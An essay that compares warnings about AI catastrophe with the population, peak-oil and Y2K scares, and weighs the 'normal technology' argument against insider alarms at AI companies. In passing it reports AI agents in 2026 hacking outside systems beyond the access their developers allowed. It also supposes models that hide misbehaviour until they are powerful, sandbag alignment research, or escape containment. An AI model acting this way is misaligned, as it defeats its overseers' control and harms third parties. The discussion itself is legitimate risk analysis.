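The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most developed case that AI's capabilities don't imply a catastrophe. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in charge. Their term "normal" includes technologies as important as these.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and adopting those products, which is slow. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electric motors because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. They expect AI adoption to be slow too, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because hospitals and power companies are cautious about new software and regulators make them more cautious. Benchmarks measure only progress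 in methods, which can be very fast while the effects on society arrive slowly enough for people to notice problems and correct them.

They also distinguish intelligence from power. How dangerous a system is depends on what people let it control, and people can limit that by restricting its access, monitoring what it does and building in ways to shut it off. They argue that a machine that took an order to make paperclips literally enough to destroy the world would have failed at many smaller tasks first, so nobody would have given it that much control.

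Evidence since then gives them some support. Naam's figures and Epoch AI's trial both suggest that high scores lead to useful work only slowly. Newsroom America reports that when METR published its judgement tasks, Kapoor said he was not surprised that the models fell short.

The two camps are closer than their titles suggest. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with Kokotajlo and Lifland, of *AI 2027*, in the magazine Asterisk. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until somebody built a much stronger form, able to do nearly everything people can, and that such an AI would not be normal at all if somebody built and deployed it in the near future. They disagree mainly about whether that will happen soon.

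The argument from slow adoption is weak when applied to AI companies themselves. A hospital may take twenty years to trust a new system, but an AI company can use its latest model in its own research the same week, without a regulator's approval. If AI can speed up AI research, capability could grow a great deal before the rest of the economy has finished adopting the previous version. This speedup appears to have begun. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarises METR's study of Anthropic as finding no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from speeding up further. The agents that hacked other systems also did not have to be adopted first, and their developers had meant to restrict their access.

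Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that research, like other jobs, has slow parts, such as choosing which question to work on. When METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, it found a substantial advance on tasks with checkable answers but thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research. Much therefore depends on how quickly models acquire judgement, and they are improving on the few existing measurements. A year earlier METR had rated every model "clearly below the bar" at designing a test of AI. By November 2026, according to Faisal, it rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", though still not good enough for METR to use.

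## Why did the earlier catastrophes not happen, and did the warnings help?

None of the three earlier catastrophes happened, and some of the people who had predicted them took this as proof that their warnings had worked. In their view, the warnings were self-defeating prophecies, which are forecasts that fail because people believe them and act on them. For example, if a doctor tells a smoker that he will be dead in five years, and this frightens him into quitting and he lives to eighty, the doctor was right to make the forecast even though it was false.

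This defence works only if the warning led people to prevent a disaster that would otherwise have happened. It doesn't work for someone who, like Ehrlich, said that no crash programme could prevent the disaster, because a programme that fed India would have proved him wrong even if his book had inspired it.

### Wheat, rice and smaller families

The programmes that raised harvests began long before *The Population Bomb* came out in May 1968. In 1943 the Rockefeller Foundation, an American charity, and the Mexican government set out to improve Mexico's crops, and the plant scientist Norman Borlaug joined them the next year. Fertiliser increased wheat harvests only up to a point, because the heavy heads pulled the tall stalks over. Borlaug crossed Mexican wheat with a Japanese dwarf variety whose short, stiff stalks stayed upright. In 1960 the Rockefeller and Ford foundations set up an institute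 in the Philippines that bred a short rice on the same principle and released it in 1966.

India bought 18,000 tonnes of the Mexican seed that year. Its wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970. An American aid official named the change the Green Revolution in March 1968, two months before Ehrlich's book appeared.

Earlier Malthusians deserve some credit for those harvests, though Ehrlich doesn't. Rockefeller officials paid for the work on rice partly because they feared that hunger in crowded Asian countries would lead to communism. Borlaug also worried about population. When he accepted the Nobel Peace Prize in 1970, he said that his work had only given the world more time and that population growth still had to slow.

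Population growth did slow. Women worldwide averaged about five children each in the 1960s and average about 2.3 now. Parents chose smaller families as more of their children survived, girls stayed in school longer and contraceptives became easier to get. But the slowdown came too late to explain why the famine predicted for the 1970s did not happen. Even if the world's growth rate had dropped immediately in 1968 from 2.1 percent a year to 1.8, the population in 1975 would have been only about 2 percent smaller, and the difference would all have been small children, who eat little.

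The alarm helped raise money for family planning, and some of the programs it paid for worked. In the Matlab district of Bangladesh, health workers began in 1977 to bring contraceptives to women's homes in about half of 141 villages. The economists Shareen Joshi and Paul Schultz found that fertility in those villages fell about 15 percent below that of the others. The women were free to refuse, so the program succeeded without the compulsion that Ehrlich was willing to consider.

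### Oil at a price worth drilling for

The peak oil movement correctly predicted that oil would become expensive, but did not expect high prices to increase production so much. Geologists had known for decades that shale held oil, but the rock is so dense that the oil can't flow to an ordinary well. Drillers now bore down a mile or more, turn the drill sideways along the layer of shale, and pump in water at high enough pressure to crack the rock, along with sand to hold the cracks open.

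A well like this costs millions of dollars and loses more than half its flow within about a year, so a company has to keep drilling new ones. That was unprofitable at the $20 a barrel common in the 1990s, but profitable at the $90 to $100 that American oil sold for from 2011 to the middle of 2014. Drillers also became much more efficient with practice, so production recovered after the price collapsed. Meanwhile, Americans cut their use of oil from 20.8 million barrels a day in 2005 to 18.5 million in 2012, though the recession accounts for some of the drop.

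The drillers were responding to the price, which would have risen even if nobody had written books about collapse. The earlier scare over the energy shortages of the 1970s is more likely to have helped. During those shortages the American government began funding research on getting gas out of shale, and in 1980 it introduced a tax credit for companies that produced such gas. George Mitchell, a Texas gas producer, worked for most of two decades to make the method profitable and succeeded in the late 1990s, before the peak oil movement had really begun.

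### What Y2K cost

Y2K is the best candidate for a self-defeating prophecy because nobody disputes that the warnings led to the repairs. People do disagree about whether most of the repairs were necessary, and the quiet New Year alone can't settle that.

Nobody knows exactly what the Y2K work cost. The U.S. Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem collected all the estimates below except the lowest world figure. John Koskinen, the White House coordinator, reached that figure by roughly doubling the American one.

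| Source of the estimate | United States | World |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department, doubled by Koskinen | $100 billion | $200 billion |
| International Data Corporation | $134 billion | $320 billion |
| Gartner | $150–225 billion | none |
| A *Newsweek* journalist | none | $500 billion |

In an interview, *What Happened to Y2K?* (US Department of State, 2000), Koskinen said that cost estimates of $300 billion and more did not "correspond to reality". Britain spent perhaps £20 billion, according to Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?*, and Australia A$12 billion. Some of this money would have been spent anyway, because many companies replaced old systems a few years early instead of repairing them.

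### The countries and firms that did little

A better test of whether the repairs mattered is what happened to people who didn't make them. Y2K was a natural experiment, meaning one that no researcher arranged. Every country reached the same date within a day, after doing very different amounts of repair work. Umpleby (2001), in *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly*, made this point, although he believed that the repairs had prevented serious harm.

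Quiggin draws the opposite conclusion from the experiment. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15 percent of Italians knew what the bug was. That November a British task force advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year. Nothing serious happened in either country, or in the schools and small firms that had made no preparations. Quiggin concludes that most of the money was wasted and that most organisations should have waited for faults to appear and repaired them then, a policy known as "fix on failure". He makes an exception for the few systems that must never stop, such as an airliner's navigation computer.

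The small firms are his best evidence. *Small Businesses Ignore Y2K at Their Own Peril* (ESJ, 1999) reported that only 41 percent of small American companies had dealt with the problem by early 1999. *Most small businesses win their Y2K gamble* (Hoover, 2000) reported that about 1.5 million never prepared. On the first working day of January, the government's help centre for small firms took about 40 calls, and none came from a firm that couldn't ship its products or pay its staff. Suppose 0.2 percent of the unprepared firms had a serious failure, and only one in a thousand of those called. The centre would then have received about three such calls on average, with only a 5 percent chance of receiving none. Some faults would have surfaced later in the year, but serious failures that day were evidently very rare.

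Italy is weaker evidence because more repairs had been made there than it seemed. When its Y2K coordinator, who had spent months without an office or a budget, began asking the main utilities about their repairs, they told him the work was done. According to Umpleby, multinational companies had been helping the utilities without telling the government. Late starters also paid less for the same work. The UN-sponsored International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) estimated that repairing a line of business code cost $1 to $2 in 1996 and a few cents by the end, once programmers had good automatic tools.

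*What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) cites 1999 spending of about $195 per telephone line in the United States and $97 in Italy, using telephone lines as a proxy for computers. The gap in total spending was probably wider, because the United States had spent most of its money before 1999. If the US total was $100 billion, it spent about $580 per line, and Italy may have spent as little as a sixth of that.

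Countries that did little to prepare for Y2K may have benefited from the work of those that did more, which would make them a poor comparison group, like untreated patients in a medical trial who had borrowed the drug from friends. The Conversation argues that those who prepared protected those who didn't, and the historian Zachary Loeb wrote in Newsday that other countries relied less on computers and borrowed American solutions. Quiggin replies that if borrowing was so easy, Australia should have waited and borrowed too. He is probably right about Australia, but not every country could have waited. Koskinen said that if everyone had held off until early 1999, the big banks would never have finished their repairs, and there would have been no finished work to copy.

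### Were the faults real?

Engineers did find faults. Thomas, who led the consulting firm Deloitte's international Y2K work, describes a Swedish nuclear plant where staff set the reactor's computers to 1 January 2000 and the computers shut the reactor down. When Chrysler did the same at a car factory, the security system wouldn't let anybody in or out. Los Angeles County estimated that about 60 percent of its systems would have stopped. The share of the American government's most important systems that could handle the date rose from only 21 percent in May 1997 to 99.9 percent by December 1999, according to GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000).

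These examples show that large organisations would have had many faults at once, but not that society would have collapsed. Shutting down is the safe response when a reactor malfunctions, and Chrysler could have propped its doors open. Koskinen thought the New York Stock Exchange couldn't have opened on 3 January without the last two years of work, but nobody can check this.

Engineers greatly overestimated the Y2K danger from chips inside machines. In late 1998 and early 1999 they expected 2 to 3 percent of the chips to fail, but after testing in the last months of 1999 they put the rate at 0.001 percent, at least two thousand times lower. They also spent about a year finding out that lifts were safe, so everyone who started later could ignore them.

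The Y2K repairs were probably worth making in large organisations with old software of their own, while small firms and people checking microwave ovens mostly wasted their money. Nobody has worked out how much of the total spending was worthwhile. Leon Kappelman, an information systems professor who worked on the preparations, guessed in Slate that 80 to 90 percent of it was well spent. Quiggin later wrote that the question "will never be resolved". Neither side of the debate is neutral, since most of the official reviewers were judging their own work and Quiggin had publicly predicted that little would happen.

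Soon after January 1, 2000, CBS News' *Poll* found that 63 percent of Americans credited the Y2K repair effort for the lack of trouble, while 32 percent thought the problem had never been serious. In a much later YouGov poll, 57 percent of Americans aged 30 and over said that people had worried too much. The questions were different, so the results don't cleanly show that opinion changed, but they fit what Loeb told KSJD (2024), that people often remember a prevented crisis as a joke.

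A warning can be a self-defeating prophecy, meaning that it leads people to prevent the disaster it predicts. This defense applies to people such as de Jager, who said that computers would fail unless programmers repaired them, but not to those who said that the repairs could not succeed in time.

### Which of these rescues could AI have?

High oil prices hurt everybody a little and rewarded the people who relieved the shortage. AI companies have a weaker incentive of this kind. Customers avoid a model that deceives them or deletes their files, so a company can earn money by correcting faults that customers notice. But a model that behaved well until it was powerful enough to misbehave would still sell well before then. Gradual adaptation is therefore a reasonable hope for harms that grow slowly and visibly, such as fraud, but a poor one for hidden faults.

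Alignment research would be a repair, like the work on Y2K, but a harder one. Programmers in 1998 knew what the fault was and how to correct it, and they could test the correction by setting a clock forward. Alignment researchers disagree about what would go wrong, and they can't test their fixes on a superintelligent model in advance. They can, however, copy a model exactly and test it in thousands of invented situations. AI may also do much of the research itself, just as automatic tools did much of the work on date code, but a model with the wrong aims might deliberately do the research badly, which was not a risk with date-checking tools.

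Alignment researchers may also have too little time. Twenty-three years passed between the start of the Mexican wheat programme and India's purchase of the seed, and most of the Y2K work took about five. If Lifland and colleagues are right that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, alignment researchers have less time than either effort took, though they may not need more if their current methods turn out to be good enough.

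AI companies also have weaker incentives to prevent harm than companies preparing for Y2K did. Quiggin argues that managers overspent on Y2K because they could expect a lawsuit if they skipped the repairs and something failed, but if they spent too much, they could always say that the money had prevented trouble. An AI company that takes too long on safety risks losing customers to a faster rival, and if it does too little, much of the harm may fall on other people.

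Deliberate restraint played little part in averting the earlier catastrophes, because nobody gave up computers and few people gave up oil. The ozone layer is a better precedent for restraint. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that damaged it, and manufacturers had substitutes to sell. AI has no obvious substitute, and a country that stopped developing it would worry that others hadn't. Still, a temporary halt could give alignment researchers some of the time they lack.

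### When is it safe to wait for a failure?

Fix on failure is often the cheaper policy, and some simple arithmetic shows when. If checking a device in advance costs c dollars and a fraction f of devices are faulty, then finding each fault costs

c ÷ f

Checking chips is worthwhile when a failure would cost more than finding the fault. Suppose it costs $10 to check a chip. If 2 percent of chips are faulty, finding each fault costs $500 on average, and a company should check nearly all of its chips. If only 0.001 percent are faulty, finding each fault costs $1 million, and the company should check only the chips whose failure would be disastrous. Engineers could learn the actual fault rate only by checking a lot of chips, so some of the spending that now looks wasteful was needed to discover how rare the faults were.

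The arithmetic assumes that somebody survives a failure and can pay for it. A failure is recoverable if people notice it, can stop it and can then undo most of the damage. A shop whose till rejects a credit card, for example, can take cash and ring an engineer. But in one of the few grave Y2K failures, a computer system used by nine British hospitals miscalculated the ages of pregnant women from January 2000, and more than 150 of them got wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome. The mistake was discovered only after a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with Down's syndrome. Correcting the software could not undo the decisions the women had already made.

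The main dispute about AI is whether people could recover from its worst failures. Narayanan and Kapoor expect smaller failures to come first as a warning. Yudkowsky and Soares expect no such warning, so people would have nothing to fix until it was too late. The AI agents that hacked outside systems in 2026 fit the first view so far, because their developers found out and could still shut them down. But those agents were much weaker than the machines Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind, so containing them doesn't show that containment will keep working.

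If one failure could kill everyone, prevention can be worthwhile even when f is very small, but there has to be some evidence for f. Otherwise anyone could justify any budget by inventing a terrible enough danger. Quiggin warns against using precaution to justify driving a risk to zero, and for Y2K he recommended repairing critical systems vigorously and watching the rest. A similar rule would suit AI. A company can wait to see what goes wrong with a chatbot that handles refunds, but it should not wait with a model that can run its own AI research or break into other computers.

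### How could anyone tell a rescue from a false alarm?

Suppose superintelligent machines have existed for ten years and have harmed hardly anyone. The AI safety movement would say alignment research had worked, and its critics would say the machines had never been dangerous. The useful evidence would come from machines built without applying that research, just as the useful evidence about Y2K came from computers nobody had repaired.

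| What people could check | If safety work averted a catastrophe | If it was a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Equally capable models trained without alignment methods | they deceive people or seek power, and do so more as they become more capable | they behave about as well as the others |
| Companies that neglected safety | they had more escapes and worse ones | they had no more than anyone else |
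| Aims that researchers read from inside models | researchers found dangerous aims and removed them | reliable methods found none, even in untreated models |

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, compared the AI extinction argument with the record of 2023 to 2025 and remained sceptical. That record covers models much weaker than a superintelligence, so it can count against claims that danger was already visible, but it provides little evidence about what stronger models would do.

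A careless AI company could also end up in Italy's position. If it copied a careful rival's published methods, or trained its model on the rival's output, its good record wouldn't show that safety work was unnecessary. Someone would have to record which methods each company used and what went wrong. Official Y2K reports were poor records of what went wrong. The Senate committee found that 32 countries, including Australia and Germany, officially reported no incidents, although reliable news services had described several. Governments and companies had no reason to publicise faults they had already corrected, and AI companies have little reason to do so either.

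Researchers could avoid some of these problems by training a model without alignment methods and studying it on isolated computers, much as Chrysler set its factory clocks forward. But if the warnings are right, this experiment becomes more dangerous as the model becomes more capable. Researchers could then safely test only models too weak to escape, and would have to infer from them how a superintelligence would behave.

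## Did the people who raised the alarm work in the industry concerned?

Few people can test an AI model, search a bank's code or measure an oil field, so most have to decide whom to believe. A natural choice is an insider, someone who works, or recently worked, in the industry that the warning is about. Oil geologists warned about peak oil and programmers warned about Y2K, so AI safety is not the only one of these movements with insiders, although its defenders often say that it differs from the earlier ones because many of the people who fear AI are building it.

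### Oil geologists, programmers and a butterfly specialist

Hubbert worked for Shell when he presented his forecast to a meeting of oil engineers in 1956. Kenneth Deffeyes, a geologist who knew him there, recalled that Shell's head office was on the phone until five minutes before the talk, asking him to withdraw it. Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère had spent their careers looking for oil, and they drew on a private industry database that few outsiders could see for their world forecasts. Matthew Simmons ran an investment bank for companies that serve oil fields, so he had some reason to welcome high prices. In 2005 he also bet the journalist John Tierney $5,000 of his own money that oil would average at least $200 a barrel in 2010, but it averaged about $80.

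Most of these men were retired or worked at a bank when they raised the alarm. Oil company executives mostly disagreed with them, and ExxonMobil bought newspaper advertisements in 2006 to deny that a peak was near. An exception was Christophe de Margerie, the head of the French company Total, who said in 2007 that even 100 million barrels a day was an optimistic forecast for world production in 2030. Production reached that level in about 2018.

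Insiders who warned about Y2K often sold the remedy too. De Jager earned his living from lectures and a website about the problem, and in 1997 the American Stock Exchange began trading options on an index, named after him, of companies that did Y2K repairs. But in March 1999, when he could still have profited from the alarm for months, he published an article called "Doomsday Avoided" saying that the worst of the danger had passed, which suggests that he was not just selling fear.

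Yourdon did not change his mind before 2000. Time's *The End Of The World As We Know It?* reported that his book was in its twelfth printing as he and his wife prepared to leave Manhattan for New Mexico. He made money from his warnings, but rearranging his life around them suggests he believed them. The same article describes Paloma O'Riley, a former Navy computer security specialist who had helped organise more than 200 local groups to prepare for the failures.

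The overpopulation movement had the weakest claim to inside knowledge. Its leader, Ehrlich, studied butterflies, but his forecast depended on how fast farmers could raise their harvests. Agronomists knew the most about that, and they were divided. William Paddock expected famine by 1975, while Borlaug worried about population growth but was already breeding the wheat that would help to feed India. Ehrlich wrote in 1968 that he had "yet to meet anyone familiar with the situation" who thought India could feed itself by 1971, but M. S. Swaminathan, a plant geneticist in Delhi, had already been working with Borlaug's wheat for five years. Among population specialists, the demographer Donald Bogue correctly argued in 1967 that the world's population growth rate was about to fall.

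Insiders in these movements were more reliable about the underlying problem than about its effects on society. Hubbert knew how oil fields decline and Yourdon knew how programs fail, but their jobs hadn't taught them how supermarkets, governments or neighbours cope with shortages. Forecasts of collapse depend on that.

### From Hinton to Coxon

When Hinton left Google in May 2023, he said he wanted to speak freely about the danger of AI. He no longer believed that general AI was decades away. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that Hinton put the chance of a catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent. At the end of May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority". Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei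 of Anthropic all signed it. The statement was easy to sign because it committed them to nothing, but by signing they publicly acknowledged a risk of extinction.

Several resignations followed. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligence, left in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, who had also worked on safety at OpenAI, called the race to build general AI a "very risky gamble". Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril". Some people left for other reasons in that period. Tech Brew (2026) reported that Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI in the same week as Sharma because the company had put advertisements in ChatGPT.

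On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked other companies, employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). An early version had 1,171 signatures, and Willison (2026) counted 1,324 a few days later. The signatories said that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier", but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

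Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September after three years in AI research, most of them at OpenAI, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He said that OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, and that Anthropic's had but were "locked in a race to get there first". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, notes that such resignations were common by then. It was unusual, however, for current Anthropic employees to agree publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and estimated the chance at more than 10 percent within a decade. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another team leader, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they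 are".

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported in November that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be solved, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Mills relied on more than two dozen unnamed sources, some from outside the companies, which employ thousands of people. Her article is good evidence that employees of both companies are arguing about this, but so few sources can't reliably show how many people are on each side.

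### Why don't they stop?

In the earlier movements, the people who warned of catastrophe were not making the thing they feared. The managers who paid for Y2K repairs were fixing a fault that earlier programmers had left, and Ehrlich could decide only the size of his own family, in which he had one child. Amodei, by contrast, puts the chance of disaster from AI at 10 to 25 percent and runs a company that builds it, so he could cancel the company's next training run.

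In 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg stopped certain experiments that moved genes between organisms and asked colleagues to do the same. They resumed the next year under safety rules, and the new diseases they had feared never appeared. So insiders can raise a false alarm even when they act on their fears. But the biologists had no products to sell and few rivals who would ignore their request, so they lost little by waiting.

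AI companies say that waiting would leave the field to somebody worse. Marks gave commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors as the reasons they keep building. The second reason is easy to put in symbols. Let r be the chance of catastrophe if a company keeps building, and s the chance if it stops and its rivals carry on. A company that cares only about avoiding catastrophe should continue when

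r < s

If an AI company thinks the chance of a catastrophe is 20 percent if it keeps building and 22 percent if it stops, it should keep building to minimize the risk. The common retort that AI developers would stop if they really believed their own warnings therefore doesn't work, because they can believe the warnings and still have reason to continue.

The argument is suspiciously convenient, though, because every company can make the same calculation with itself as the careful one, and they can't all be right. Each also has to count the pressure its own progress puts on the others, which raises r. Coxon told Axios that he sometimes noticed "excessive paranoia" at Anthropic about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pressing on.

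Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) refers to a standard problem in game theory, in which each side does better by pressing on whatever the others do, although they would all prefer that everyone held back. The usual solution is an agreement that binds everyone, and the July signatories asked for the means to make one. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) examined Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company publishes before it sells shares to the public, and concluded that Anthropic will not pace its development unless the whole industry does.

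### What did the warnings cost?

A warning is more believable when it costs the speaker something, because someone who doesn't mean it has less reason to pay. Coxon paid. Anthropic's staff receive their shares only after six months, and he left after four, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He still owns shares in OpenAI, but he accused OpenAI as well, so his post put at risk the shares he had kept. Kokotajlo did something similar in 2024. He refused to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI, and expected to lose shares that he said made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth. (OpenAI later let him keep them.)

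Hinton gave up less, since he was 75 and could afford to retire. Hubinger and Marks kept their jobs, so as far as an outsider can see, they lost little by making their statements. But they did take a risk, because their employer was preparing to go public and they contradicted the impression that it had things under control.

Some of the leaders also voiced these fears before they had anything to sell. In February 2015, ten months before he and others announced OpenAI, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". This was nearly eight years before ChatGPT was released, which is evidence against the claim that he invented the danger to promote the product.

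People with no stake in these companies give similar numbers. In 2022 the research group AI Impacts surveyed machine learning researchers, many of them at universities. Nolan reports that the typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. When asked about the chance of this happening specifically because humans lost control of advanced AI, the typical respondent gave 10 percent. The second event is part of the first, so it can't be more likely, and the inconsistency shows how unreliable such estimates are. Only about one in six of the researchers replied, and worried people may have been more likely to reply. Still, the survey makes it hard to believe that the fear exists only among people who benefit from it financially.

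Most of these people probably mean what they say, but they could still be mistaken. Yourdon was wrong about Y2K even though he believed his own warnings strongly enough to move house.

Knowledge matters more, and here the AI insiders are somewhat better placed than Yourdon was. They see models that the public can't, and Hubinger works on alignment, which is part of the last step. His statement that Anthropic has no plan for aligning a superintelligence is close to a first-hand account of his own work. But his claim that everyone might die also depends on what governments and armies could do about a hostile machine, and he has no special knowledge of that.

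### Fear as advertising

Critics of the AI companies think the companies' warnings also serve as advertising, because only a very capable machine could take over the world, and a very capable machine is worth a lot of money. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a public relations blunder or "fear marketing" ahead of the share sale.

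Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering on 19 November 2026, the most any company has raised in one, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares opened 34 percent above the offer price, and the company was briefly worth more than $2 trillion. Dina (2026) reported in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that staff could sell a tenth of their shares that day. OpenAI is preparing its own public offering.

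It can be sensible for a company to tell investors that its product could kill them. Even for an investor who takes it literally, a 10 percent chance of extinction should lower the value of a share by only about 10 percent, and in the bad case no other investment would be worth anything either. The share would regain that value if investors came to think the product was modestly more powerful. The high opening price shows that months of warnings had not frightened buyers away, though it doesn't show that the warnings had attracted them.

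Anthropic's prospectus offers a partial test, because if fear sold shares, the company should have been at its most frightening there. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and an admission that the insurance industry might be unable to cover an AI disaster. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) counts 69,800 words in the section on risks, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus. Mowshowitz, however, thought that Anthropic's prospectus played the danger down by mentioning extinction only briefly and trying to make the company sound normal.

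Both readings are fair, since the passages are extraordinary for a prospectus but mild compared with what Hubinger wrote. Companies fill these sections with warnings because shareholders can sue over a risk that the company hid, so the length reflects legal caution more than marketing. The mild wording is also evidence against the theory that the warnings are advertising, as is Coxon's remark that executives tone down for the press what they say in private. Coxon is only one witness, but Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* says that its reporters had talked with dozens of people at the companies for months and found them "increasingly spooked".

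Looking dangerous has also hurt AI companies. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, the White House forced Anthropic to take two models offline worldwide in June on national security grounds. In October the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. Its inquiry concerns safety incidents and consumer protection, so the warnings did not cause it, but a company under investigation has good reason not to call its product deadly. A firm that wanted only to impress investors could have announced mathematical proofs without warning of extinction.

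Cal Newport, a computer scientist who thinks today's AI cannot become superintelligent on its own, suspects that AI companies take risks out of belief rather than for profit. He argues in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that the danger comes from a narrow kind of system, agents that run for days without supervision and have hacking tools but few safety checks. He says the companies could drop these agents and lose almost no revenue, and guesses that they carry on because they hope to create something like a god. If so, their fear of AI is sincere, which makes them more alarming. But he gives no figures for his claim about revenue, and Anthropic's own account contradicts it. By Mowshowitz's reading, the company told investors that using AI to improve AI is central to its business, and that it would lose to its rivals without it.

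Marketing may well affect when a company issues a warning and how it words it, but it doesn't explain why people give up shares to say the same thing more bluntly.

### Rules that would suit the leaders

A company can also profit from a warning that leads to rules harmful to its rivals. A large AI company can hire lawyers and safety testers to satisfy a regulator, but a small one may be unable to. On this view, the leading companies exaggerate the danger to keep newcomers out.

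Some of what they ask for does serve their commercial interests. Willison notes that shortly before the July statement, Anthropic had called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations". Distillation means training a model on the output of a better one, which is a cheap way to catch up, so Anthropic would benefit from a crackdown whether or not AI is dangerous. Anthropic also said it had never sought a ban on open-weights models, which anyone can download and run. Even an agreement to slow down together might suit the leading companies, because it would spare them some of the cost of racing each other, much as a cartel spares its members a price war.

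A limit on the most advanced models would be a poor way to protect a lead, though, because the companies in front would have to wait at the limit while the others caught up. The July signatories also came from fiercely competing companies, and asked for an international effort that would restrain their own employers first. Most of them are ordinary employees whose shares would probably lose value in a long slowdown.

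The economist Bruce Yandle described in 1983 how American Baptists and bootleggers had both supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists because they thought drinking was wrong and the bootleggers because the laws brought them customers. AI regulation may have both kinds of supporters, sometimes in the same company. Support from people who would profit from a rule doesn't show that its other supporters are insincere, or that AI is harmless. It is a good reason to examine each proposed rule separately, and to be more suspicious of a ban on distillation (training one AI model on another's outputs) than of a limit that binds the company proposing it.

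### Worried people apply for the job

People who fear AI are unusually keen to work on it, which weakens the insiders' evidence more than any other explanation does, without implying bad faith. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 and have always presented their company as the more careful one. Leike also joined Anthropic after leaving OpenAI. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about AI, describes two groups inside these companies, people who work there because they believe AI will kill everybody without their help, and people who would rather build superhuman AI than do anything else.

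Suppose a fraction w of all AI researchers are very worried, and that a worried researcher is a times as likely as any other to join a particular company. The worried share of its staff is then

aw ÷ (aw + 1 − w)

If one researcher in ten is worried, and worried researchers are nine times as likely as others to join the company, half its staff will be worried even if none of them learned anything frightening there. Their fear would then be evidence about recruitment. Marks's remark about senior staff has the same weakness. Senior people may worry more because they know more, but they also tend to have joined earliest, when such companies mostly attracted people who already feared AI.

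Selection can't explain why someone changed his mind after he was hired. Hinton had worked on neural networks for about half a century before he became alarmed. Matthew Rahtz, an engineer at Google who had tested AI capabilities for three years, wrote beneath the July statement that the recent pace of progress had "been a shock". Such changes of mind are the most informative evidence insiders can offer, though they are better evidence about the speed of progress than about extinction. The companies could supply more by asking all their staff the same questions anonymously every few months and publishing the answers grouped by hiring date. The results would show whether new models had frightened people who started out calm.

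### Insiders who aren't worried

Yann LeCun is as much an insider as Hinton. He, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for the research behind modern AI, and LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist for years. Bengio and Hinton both signed the 2023 statement, but LeCun has "zero concerns" about human extinction and calls Amodei "deluded" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He blames the hacking by AI agents on leaky test environments (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*).

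LeCun has long argued that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate. He says people have that wish because they evolved as social animals, and a machine would have it only if somebody built it in. The usual answer is that a machine could seek power without any such wish, as the one in Bostrom's paperclip example does. Prizes don't settle this disagreement, because it is partly about machines that don't exist yet.

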